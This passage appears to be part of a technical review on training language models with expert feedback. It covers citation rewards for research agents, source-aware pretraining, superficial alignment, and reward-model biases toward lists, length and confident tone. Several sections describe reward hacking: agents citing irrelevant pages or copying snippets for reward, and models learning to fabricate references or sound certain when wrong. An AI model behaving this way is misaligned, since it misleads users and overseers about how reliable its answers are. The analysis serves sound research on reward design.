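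Feedback on whether a quote supports a claim doesn't teach a model whether to trust the source. A historian can judge the source herself, but only for the answers she reads.

### Rewards for research agents

Newer systems choose their own searches. A deep research agent searches several times, reads pages and papers, and writes a long report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe an open 8-billion-parameter agent of this kind in *DR Tulu*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples of research, most of them written by GPT-5, and then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with eight reports per question.

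Language models wrote the rubrics for these reports and did the marking, so the experiment shows how rewards for citations work, but not what experts would add. The training loss excluded the text that search tools returned, so the model practised searching and writing but was not trained to reproduce the pages it had read.

Besides the rubric score, each report earned a separate reward for its citations. A program splits the report into claims and looks up the snippets of text that each claim cites. A language model then judges how far the snippets support the claim (fully 1, partly 0.5, not at all 0) and whether they are relevant to it (1 or 0). With $s$ for support and $p$ for relevance, a claim that cites something scores

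$$f = \frac{2sp}{s+p},$$

or zero if both are zero. If a claim cites nothing, it scores 1 when it needs no citation and 0 when it does. The reward for the whole report is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,v,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over all claims and $v$ is the share of cited identifiers that belong to snippets the agent really retrieved.

The table applies this formula to reports on the Treaty of Tordesillas in which every claim needs a source and all claims are the same kind.

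| What the claims cite | $\bar f$ | $v$ | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty, which fully supports them | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A school textbook, which fully supports them | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A relevant page that supports them in part | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A real page that has nothing to do with them | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| An invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can't gain reward by inventing a source here, because a program compares every identifier with the list of retrieved snippets. (The zero for $\bar f$ in that row assumes that the judge treats missing text as no support.) But citing an irrelevant page gets more reward than citing nothing, so part of this reward is for the look of a citation. A separate format reward adds a little more for including at least one citation of any kind.

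Agents can also exploit a check of whether a snippet supports a claim, most easily by copying the snippet. Shao and colleagues give such copying as an example of behaviour that their rubrics can discourage. During training, a language model compares the agent's reports and adds criteria to the rubrics, including negative ones that subtract points for undesirable patterns it finds.

### Switching the citation reward off

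DR Tulu's citations improved substantially during reinforcement learning. On ScholarQA-CS2, a test with questions about scientific literature, evaluators measured citation precision (roughly, the share of citations that support their claims) and recall (the share of claims that have the support they need). Qwen3-8B with the same search tools scored 53.7% for precision and 40.3% for recall. These scores rose to 65.3% and 51.6% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 90.5% and 71.6% after reinforcement learning.

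Shao and colleagues tested whether the citation reward was responsible for the agent's progress. They made two copies of the agent after 650 steps of reinforcement learning and trained both to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy trained without it averaged 61.2 across four tests, and the copy trained with it averaged 60.6. The team concludes that the rubrics produced most of the gains.

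This result covers only the second half of those 1,300 steps. Both copies had already trained on GPT-5's well-cited examples and then received the citation reward for 650 steps. By then, the reward had levelled off, according to the team, so there was little left to learn from it. The comparison shows that a model which can already cite doesn't quickly forget how, but testing whether it would have learned to cite equally well from rubrics alone would take two runs that differ from the first step.

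The average is also a poor measure of citation quality, because only part of it depends on citations. ScholarQA-CS2 is the most informative of the four tests for this purpose, since two of the four measures in its score concern citations. The copies scored 86.7 on it without the reward and 86.4 with it, so citation quality probably didn't fall much over this period.

The main training run was much longer. The team switched the citation reward off at step 650 because checking every claim was slow, and trained the model without it for 2,700 steps. Citation performance dropped, so they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. This was a single run with no comparison, but it suggests that the habit of citing sources well can fade without the reward. The final precision of 90.5% was measured just after the second period of citation training.

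In some shorter runs, which give a hint about the early stage, the team trained an earlier version of the agent for 500 steps with three kinds of rubric. Scores on ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 7 to 10 points with all three, even with a general rubric that didn't mention citations. On the other three tests, scores changed by between −3.6 and +0.4 points. The citation reward was probably active throughout, since the team's shorter experiments kept it on for the first 650 steps. It may well explain why ScholarQA-CS2, the only one of the four tests that depends heavily on citations, improved so much. However, these runs used only questions about scientific literature, which ScholarQA-CS2 also tests, and the team doesn't report the citation scores separately.

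### Primary and secondary sources

The historian wanted the report to cite the treaty rather than a textbook. DR Tulu's citation reward can't teach a model this preference, because a report gets full marks for citing either.

Other agents have similar rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives citation quality a weight of 0.2, alongside 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for using the search tools. Its agent trains on questions built from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, and it can search only these during training. On a historical question, it could cite an encyclopaedia article but not a treaty. An agent can't learn to choose a primary source that isn't in the collection it searches.

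DR Tulu may have learned some preference for good sources from its supervised training examples, which GPT-5 wrote under instructions to prefer authoritative sources, such as peer-reviewed papers. But an authoritative source can still be a secondary one, such as a peer-reviewed review article that only summarises experiments other people published.

The most relevant test involving experts used 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants, with answers that medical specialists had collected for a study of gene therapies. Each question stated which kinds of evidence were preferred, and one score, evidence quality, measured whether the agent's cited statements contained the kind requested, such as laboratory tests on a patient's cells. Although DR Tulu had not been trained on this task, it did considerably better than the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same search tools.

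This shows that the agent can look for a particular kind of evidence when the question asks for it, but not that it would prefer such evidence without being told. In one printed example, DR Tulu had to explain how a variant in the CACNA1A gene causes disease. It cited a children's hospital information page for the general claim that certain migraines come from variants that make the protein overactive. It did acknowledge that it had found no direct measurements for this variant, an admission an expert would want.

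A rubric could directly reward a preference for primary sources, as the historian's does with its criterion about the treaty's text. She would need to write similar criteria for many questions before the model could learn the general pattern. Neither DR Tulu nor the DEEPRUBRIC agent was trained this way, so it is still unclear whether the preference would carry over to new subjects.

### Why models forget their sources

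Without a search tool, a model can cite a document for a fact only if its weights connect the two. Ordinary pretraining does little to form this connection, because it trains the model to predict the next token, and the text after a sentence rarely names the web page the sentence appears on. A common fact also appears in thousands of documents, so the model can learn it without learning any particular source.

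The reversal curse is also a problem, because a title usually comes before the facts in a document, but to cite a source the model has to go from the fact to the title.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to create the missing connection between facts and their sources. They generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames. For example, one document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, gives facts about three other people, and has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the documents with their identifiers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and give the identifier of the source. They used questions about half of the documents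 for fine-tuning and tested the model on the other half.

The model rarely cited the right document in the test when the identifier appeared only at the start or only at the end of each document. According to the team, the model had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, while a question concerns a single fact in it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. Placing it once at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

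With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of those answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of the questions. With random eight-digit numbers in place of the surname pieces, the model answered 95.9% correctly but found the source for only 39.8% of these answers.

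The model could state many facts but not name their sources, which suggests that learning a fact and learning its source are partly separate. A test with additional training data supports this. Repeating facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Citations improved only when the training data included each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

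The method has drawbacks. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When several documents were packed into one training sequence, as is usual, the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, so the team had to stop it from using text across document boundaries. Every document consisted of short, uniform sentences about invented people, so real text would probably be harder.

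### Citing real documents from memory

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITE PRETRAIN*, repeated the idea with Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents that models could not have seen before, which proved much harder. They used titles as identifiers. In the simplest version, called passive indexing, the title follows the text and the model has to learn the connection by itself. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on the invented biographies, brought little or no improvement.

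Their own method, active indexing, uses a language model to write exercises in both directions. In the forward exercises, the question names a document and the answer gives facts from it. In the backward exercises, the model has to combine passages from several related documents and cite the right title for each statement. The exercises total 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the length of the original documents.

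The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B. For questions on scientific papers and fictional documents, a citation counts as correct only if it names the document the question was made from.

| Source of the questions | No extra pretraining | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
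| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Wikipedia titles are often the names of people and things, so a model can guess that a fact about Lisbon comes from the article "Lisbon" without remembering the article. For the other sources, nearly all of the ability to cite them came from active indexing.

A separate experiment with only the fictional documents shows why simple repetition fails. Huang and colleagues asked each model for a document's title, once after the full text and once after the model's own answer to a question.

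| Training | Right title after the full text | Right title after its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Passive indexing, more passes | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 54.2% |

More passes through the same text helped the model recognise documents but not cite them. Fine-tuning on a single corrected answer from the historian would resemble passive indexing, since the model would see the reference to the treaty after only one wording of one fact. It might then give the reference for that question but not when a user asks about the treaty in another way.

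The model with active indexing did more than guess from the wording of titles. When many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one did, it still named the right document about 40% of the time, compared with 56% for the easiest titles. Its answers were also more accurate. On the fictional documents in the main experiment, 31.9% were correct, compared with 24.8% with passive indexing, probably because the exercises restated the facts in many forms. Training a model to remember its sources can therefore also teach it facts.

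Both teams restricted the model to identifiers that existed, so it could not invent a document. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, between two thirds and three quarters of the citations were still wrong by the benchmark's measure, though some of these may have named another document that also contained the answer.

Citations based on search results were better than citations from memory when the search engine was good, but worse when the results were poor. Combining the two generally worked best. A correct citation from memory shows only that the document supports the answer, not that the model learned the fact from it.

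### References that only look right

A fabricated reference names a work that doesn't exist. In the years after ChatGPT appeared, such references were very common in the output of models without a search tool. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fabrication rates of 86% and up to 91.4%. Even when a reference was real, models attributed the wrong content to it in 24–46% of cases. Newer models have long since replaced the ones studied, so these figures are weak evidence of current rates.

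In the same paper, GPT-4.1 without search had a citation precision of 23% for Wikipedia and zero for web pages and scientific papers. The model had to produce the exact titles used in the benchmark, but a language model had made up the titles of some web pages, so GPT-4.1 could not have known them. The zeros therefore don't measure how often it fabricated sources.

When a model uses search, the usual problem with its citations is that the page exists but doesn't support the claim. Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with several commercial systems from 2025 on ScholarQA-CS2.

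| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% |

The comparison favours DR Tulu because its training rewarded something very close to what the test measures. DR Tulu also cites short snippets, whereas OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 give only web addresses, so the evaluators had to download the pages and may not always have recovered the passage the system used. Still, even if every sentence in such a report has a link, users can't assume that the linked page contains what the sentence states.

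Whether feedback corrects this depends on what the judge looks at. Authority bias is the tendency to trust a claim because an authority seems to support it. A judge with this bias might prefer "1493 (Ferreira, *Iberian Diplomacy*, p. 112)", which cites an invented book, to a plain "1494".

GopherCite's human raters could read the quotes offered as evidence, and the mere presence of a quote did little to persuade them. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with quotes of different quality and asked raters whether each pair was plausible and supported. Only 3.5% of pairs passed when the quote was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, compared with 19.1% for the article's first sentence and 83.5% for a paragraph chosen by a human annotator. But the raters had been told to check the quote, and a random sentence is easy to dismiss. The result doesn't show how they would have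 reacted to a convincing reference that they could not read.

Automated judges sometimes have to assess a citation without the source's text too. Under one of the citation-checking prompts in *DR Tulu*, a judge that has only a source's title should count the claim as supported if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. In DR Tulu, the title belongs to a source that the agent had retrieved, but a judge with the same instructions could not detect an invented title.

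Suppose that a model has no search tool and a busy rater approves any answer with a reference, without looking it up. If two of eight answers contain a reference, GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. Training then makes the tokens of both references more likely, whether or not the works exist. A model can produce a plausible reference from just a familiar name, a likely title and a year, but most models lack the memory needed to produce a true one. If only 2.4% of the references were correct, the precision that passive indexing achieved on scientific papers, this rater would reinforce about forty wrong references for every right one. After enough such feedback, the model should cite and fabricate more often.

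This is an inference from how the update works. The experiments with GopherCite and DR Tulu don't test it, because their judges generally saw the cited text during training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model without search, one on ratings from people who look up every reference and one on ratings from people who don't, and count the references each invents. Counting them on questions outside the training set too would show whether the model had learned to fabricate in general.

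The historian can avoid teaching fabrication by opening the references, but her verdicts also need to favor answers the model can produce. If she approves only answers with a genuine reference and a model without search never produces one, all eight answers fail and the model learns nothing. If she rates an answer without a reference above one with an invented reference, training can make invented references less likely.

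## Length, layout and tone

The historian's third objection to the Tordesillas answer was that it was too long. This may be the easiest of her objections to address through training, because the model can already write short answers and only has to do so more often. According to one influential hypothesis, nearly all training after pretraining similarly changes how often a model does things it can already do.

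### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. Alignment here means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

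The team put together 1,000 examples: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction, 50 from a collection of language tasks, and 200 whose answers they wrote themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The team then fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

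Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a smaller model's answers on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the grade, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point.

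LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. With 30 conversations added to the data, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is good evidence that it already had the ability.

However, these tests measured whether people liked the answers and whether the answers met the request, not how many facts the model knew before and after training. In one printed conversation, LIMA mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then writes a story in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. The story reads well, and a rater could easily miss the mistake.

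### More examples, better answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy.

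The team also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes in maths and multi-step questions. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. This supports the hypothesis for format but not for reasoning.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 maths solutions. They used the instructions from the LIMA study to ask GPT-4o which model's answers to maths problems it preferred.

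| Training examples | Maths accuracy | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Maths solutions | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the chattier, LIMA-trained model, although most of that model's answers were wrong. On multi-step factual questions, however, the more accurate model won 57% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained model won 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new knowledge, using 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. They compared the base model with a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older facts. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question asked who that artist's father was. The table shows accuracy on the two-step questions.

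| Model | Before learning about the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Model with practice | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The team concludes that later training helps a model both learn new facts and use them. The evidence for use is stronger. Fine-tuning on the events helped the two models about equally, adding 28 points for the practised model and 25 for the base model. With the event in the prompt, the practised model gained 44 points and the base model 22. Practice therefore seems to have helped mainly with using facts in the prompt. But both models learned new facts from fine-tuning, so the strict version of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, is false.

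### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. The last layer of a language model multiplies the model's internal state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to give every possible next token a score. The team froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to this layer:

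$$\text{scores} = (W+\Delta W)\,h_t.$$

The correction learned to imitate the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version of the same model. The correction could change which token the model chose, but not how the model processed the text before choosing.

| Model and test | Base model | Last layer corrected | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, school maths | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, school maths | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
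| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across both sizes, the correction reproduced 58% of the gain in maths, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and all of the gain in avoiding harmful answers. The base and aligned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the correction removed nearly all of the difference.

Those first tokens can affect whether the rest of the answer is right. In a problem about the price of pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and got $203. The corrected model began with "To find" and worked step by step. This change in layout improved its reasoning, and it got all three subtotals right, but it added them up to $894 instead of $694. The aligned model followed the same steps and added the subtotals correctly.

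The last layer is a questionable boundary for what counts as superficial, since training can change other layers without adding knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined six open models before and after later training. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states whether a statement was true, even if it contained a negation, such as "Lisbon is not in Spain". Yet several base models answered questions about such statements poorly, and later training fixed this. The base models already represented the information, as the hypothesis predicts, but the fix depended on weights in the middle layers.

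Later training can also make a model worse at using its information. Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their answers were less accurate on average after later training, although the classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text well.

### The shortest program

Much of this dispute depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information needed to adapt a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the task's complexity is

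$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P$ is a program that can use the model. Its length in bits includes everything it adds, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights, but not standard software libraries. In this version, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

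The programs were often tiny. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths without adaptation. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. This fits the result for the 26-byte adapter described earlier.

Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed more to reach its best scores, about 625 kilobytes for 67.6% in maths and 3.1 megabytes for 68.5% in instruction following. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4% in maths. After further training by their developers, both models needed at most about 1.25 kilobytes to get close to their best scores, which were higher than before (82.8% in maths for SmolLM3). The later training made good performance much easier to reach, perhaps partly because the developers had included training data for both tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

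This definition answers some of the criticism. The finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples no longer contradicts the hypothesis, because a higher target score can require a longer program. Adapting a model by correcting only its last layer gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods, so its results probably understate how much a small change can do. All the reported sizes are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

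The definition settles much less about facts, because it counts bits regardless of what they describe. At 20 bits per name, the 545-byte program would have room for about 200 treaty witnesses, so a short program could teach a model new facts as well as a format. The tasks in the study (maths, translation and instruction following) also didn't require facts missing from pretraining. The hypothesis could therefore be true of a model's abilities in general but false for the historian's correction about Diogo Pais.

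### How layout gets into the reward

Format is also easy to teach by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers with more lists and bold text. In pairs of answers made to differ in only one such feature, GPT-4 Turbo gave the version with bold text a win rate of 89.5% and the version with a list about 76%. An unbiased judge would give each about 50%.

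To see how little data it takes to create such a bias, they removed all answers with lists from a set of preference data. They then added a few pairs of answers that were the same except that the preferred one had a list.

| List pairs added, relative to the data | How often the reward model preferred lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

Even 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs. The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, because the list was the only difference within these pairs and no other pair contained a list. In ordinary data, other examples could correct the bias. But an expert who reviews a few hundred answers and happens to like bullet points could have a similar effect if nobody else's reviews vary the layout.

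A language model trained on such rewards can exaggerate the preference. The effect was strongest when the model kept writing new answers for the biased reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used lists and bold text about as often as a model trained once on 60,000, and it used them more often after further rounds.

Reward models can also exaggerate what people like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined the data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. In tests with specially written pairs, preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. These figures come from different pairs, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the models exaggerate. People liked structure in the specially written pairs too,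 and the reward models disagreed with the majority of annotators only about 15% of the time.

Disagreement was much higher, at over 50%, for jargon and vagueness. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with many general claims than to answers with a few specific ones. Such a model might score a paragraph about exploration, diplomacy and trade above the sentence "Spain and Portugal signed the treaty in June 1494", which would undo much of what the historian was trying to teach.

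### Overcorrection and confidence

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on maths problems with three answers each: a correct answer of about 170 words, the same answer padded to about 480 words, and a wrong answer of about 180 words. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a good reward model should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

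The oldest model couldn't tell the short correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, which suggests that it was rewarding length. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. It made these models more likely to prefer the wrong answer.

Tone also had a large effect. When a correct answer began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with doubt. Training on these rewards would teach a model to sound certain whether or not it knew the answer.

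Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal states for long and short answers, and removed that component from each state $h$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the direction of the difference, scaled to length 1. The same method reduced the bias against uncertainty. Average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one point. But the method could not fix the reward models' tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion without also making them agree less with correct ones.

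A longer answer can also contain more useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the error rate on questions where annotators preferred the longer answer. A useful test therefore needs cases where cues such as length and formatting favor the worse answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such cases from real user votes, using pairs in which the user rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

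### Why format comes first

Zhang and colleagues note that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content. A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a model uses a list in a share $q$ of its answers, and that a list raises the average reward by $d$. If a single number $z$ controlled this habit, with $q=\sigma(z)$, the gradient of the expected reward would be

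$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial z} = d\,q(1-q).$$

If the model uses lists half the time and a list adds 0.1 to the reward, the gradient towards lists is 0.025 for each question. It points the same way for every question where judges like lists, so it adds up to 25 over 1,000 such questions. The correct date might add a full point, but if the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the gradient towards it is 0.001. That gradient comes from a single question, so the total gradient towards lists is 25,000 times as large.

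Real models don't store each habit as a separate number, and GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, so the true ratio will differ. But the calculation explains why a model should quickly learn a feature that it already produces often and that helps a little on many questions. It also explains why this learning stops once nearly every answer has a list, since $1-q$ and the gradient are then close to zero. Slower improvements can continue.

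The same applies to supervised fine-tuning, where every example repeats the expert's style but perhaps only one contains the date. Reward models have a similar bias towards format, because a list looks the same in any subject, whereas checking a date requires knowing it. This helps the historian if she really wants shorter answers, since the model should learn brevity from reviews of many topics.

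### Clearer or just better-looking

Lambert argues in *Beyond "Just Style"* that changes in style matter. People value a good retelling of familiar material, as the success of the popular history book *Sapiens* shows, and he regards style as inseparable from information. He notes that Llama 3 did very well on Arena, where users compare models' answers, and that people generally attribute this to its succinct and clever style. He counts it as a real benefit if training makes a model more enjoyable to use.

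He compares two versions of the same model, Tülu 3, on a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, the model gave similar information in a longer answer with numbered lists and bold headings. Lambert explains that many users like long answers because they seem thorough and trustworthy, especially to someone reading quickly. (Rubrics can also make answers longer, by rewarding each additional point.)

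But he acknowledges that developers can take this too far. In 2023, Alibaba reported that after preference training, people rated its Qwen models higher but the models scored lower on benchmarks. Olmo 3's developers later chose a version that was better at maths, coding and reasoning over versions that AI judges had scored higher for chat quality.

Asking people which answer they prefer can't show whether a new layout is clearer or only looks better. A more direct test would give two groups of readers the same claims in different layouts and check what they could do with them. If the new layout is clearer, readers should find the date faster and remember it more accurately. If it only looks better, they may rate the answer more highly and feel more confident without learning any more from it. (To find out whether the facts have improved, researchers would instead compare answers with the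 same format.)

Researchers could also include a wrong date in both versions. A clear layout should make the mistake easier to notice, while superficial polish might make readers more likely to believe it. The historian can check the facts, but she shouldn't be one of the readers. She already knows when Spain and Portugal signed the treaty, so she can't easily tell whether the answer would make the date clear to someone who doesn't.

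## Training on expert checklists

A well-presented answer can win a comparison even if its date is wrong. A rubric should make this harder, because the judge checks the date separately. But the model still trains on a single reward, so the rubric's effect depends heavily on how the marks are added up.

### From marks to a reward

The usual reward is the weighted share of the available points:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

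where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is the judge's mark, 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion that describes a fault, such as recommending an unsafe drug, has a negative weight and lowers the reward, though usually not below zero.

Suppose the historian writes a longer checklist for the Tordesillas question. She gives four points for the year 1494 and one point each for six details: the two crowns, the papal bulls, Columbus, the dividing line, Brazil and the sea route to India.

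| Answer | Points for the year | Points for details | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the two crowns and the year 1494 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Six paragraphs with every detail and the year 1493 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward, even though the year has four times the weight of any other item. If a group of eight rollouts contains four correct answers and four wrong ones, GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training makes the wrong year, 1493, more likely. A long answer with the right year would score 1 and beat both, if the model wrote one. Giving the year six points instead of four would put the short correct answer ahead, 0.58 to 0.5. But to choose that weight, the historian would have to foresee how many easy points a wrong answer could collect.

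### What physicians ask for

Medicine has the best-known checklists of this kind. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with lay users and clinicians, including a selection of 1,000 difficult ones called HealthBench Hard. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a judge model marks answers against them. Physicians also wrote 34 consensus criteria for situations that come up repeatedly. One of these concerns whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

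Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared marks from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians' marks on the consensus criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how physicians' preferences differ from those of lay users. The researchers took 7,034 medical questions from public collections in which users had compared two answers, and had three physicians compare the same answers. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was a moderate 0.47. The physicians' choices matched the original users' choices 60–64% of the time.

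A kappa can't be compared directly with a match rate, but the physicians' match rate can be calculated from the other figures. When the three physicians weren't unanimous, they split two to one, so one of the three possible pairs still agreed. Any two physicians therefore made the same choice about 70% of the time. They agreed with one another only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than with lay users. One expert's preference is thus fairly weak evidence of what experts in general prefer, and the team used the majority choice.

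GPT-5.1 then drafted a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested changes and a second reviewed them, repeating the process until both agreed. Three quarters of the checklists needed only one round. The project took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly five minutes and $2 per question. This was affordable because the physicians corrected GPT-5.1's drafts instead of writing their own criteria.

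### Large gains on HealthBench

Lyu and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-5.1 use HealthBench's criteria to write three good answers to each of 3,000 questions, then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on these answers. The model's score on the same questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. They conclude that the model memorised the rubrics without learning to apply them more widely.

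Fine-tuning doesn't always fail in this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes fine-tuning a similar model on about 26,000 answers from several subjects, each the best of six according to a checklist. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.1% to 35.1%. The larger number and variety of questions may explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning worked much better in *ClinAlign*, which trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows the results with the drafts from GPT-5.1, the versions corrected by physicians, and two other sets explained below.

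| Training checklists | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 66.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.1 drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2% | 85.3% | 50.5% |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 81.7% | 55.3% |
| From general principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 51.0% |
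| From principles, more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 87.2% | 61.3% |

On HealthBench Hard, the model gained 16 points with the drafts alone and 17.7 with the corrected checklists. The corrections made more difference on the full HealthBench and on medical reasoning, but the score for safety and ethics was lower with them. Even the drafts contained some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 was shown which answer the physicians preferred. The experiment therefore shows what the corrections added, but not how well the model would have done without any input from physicians.

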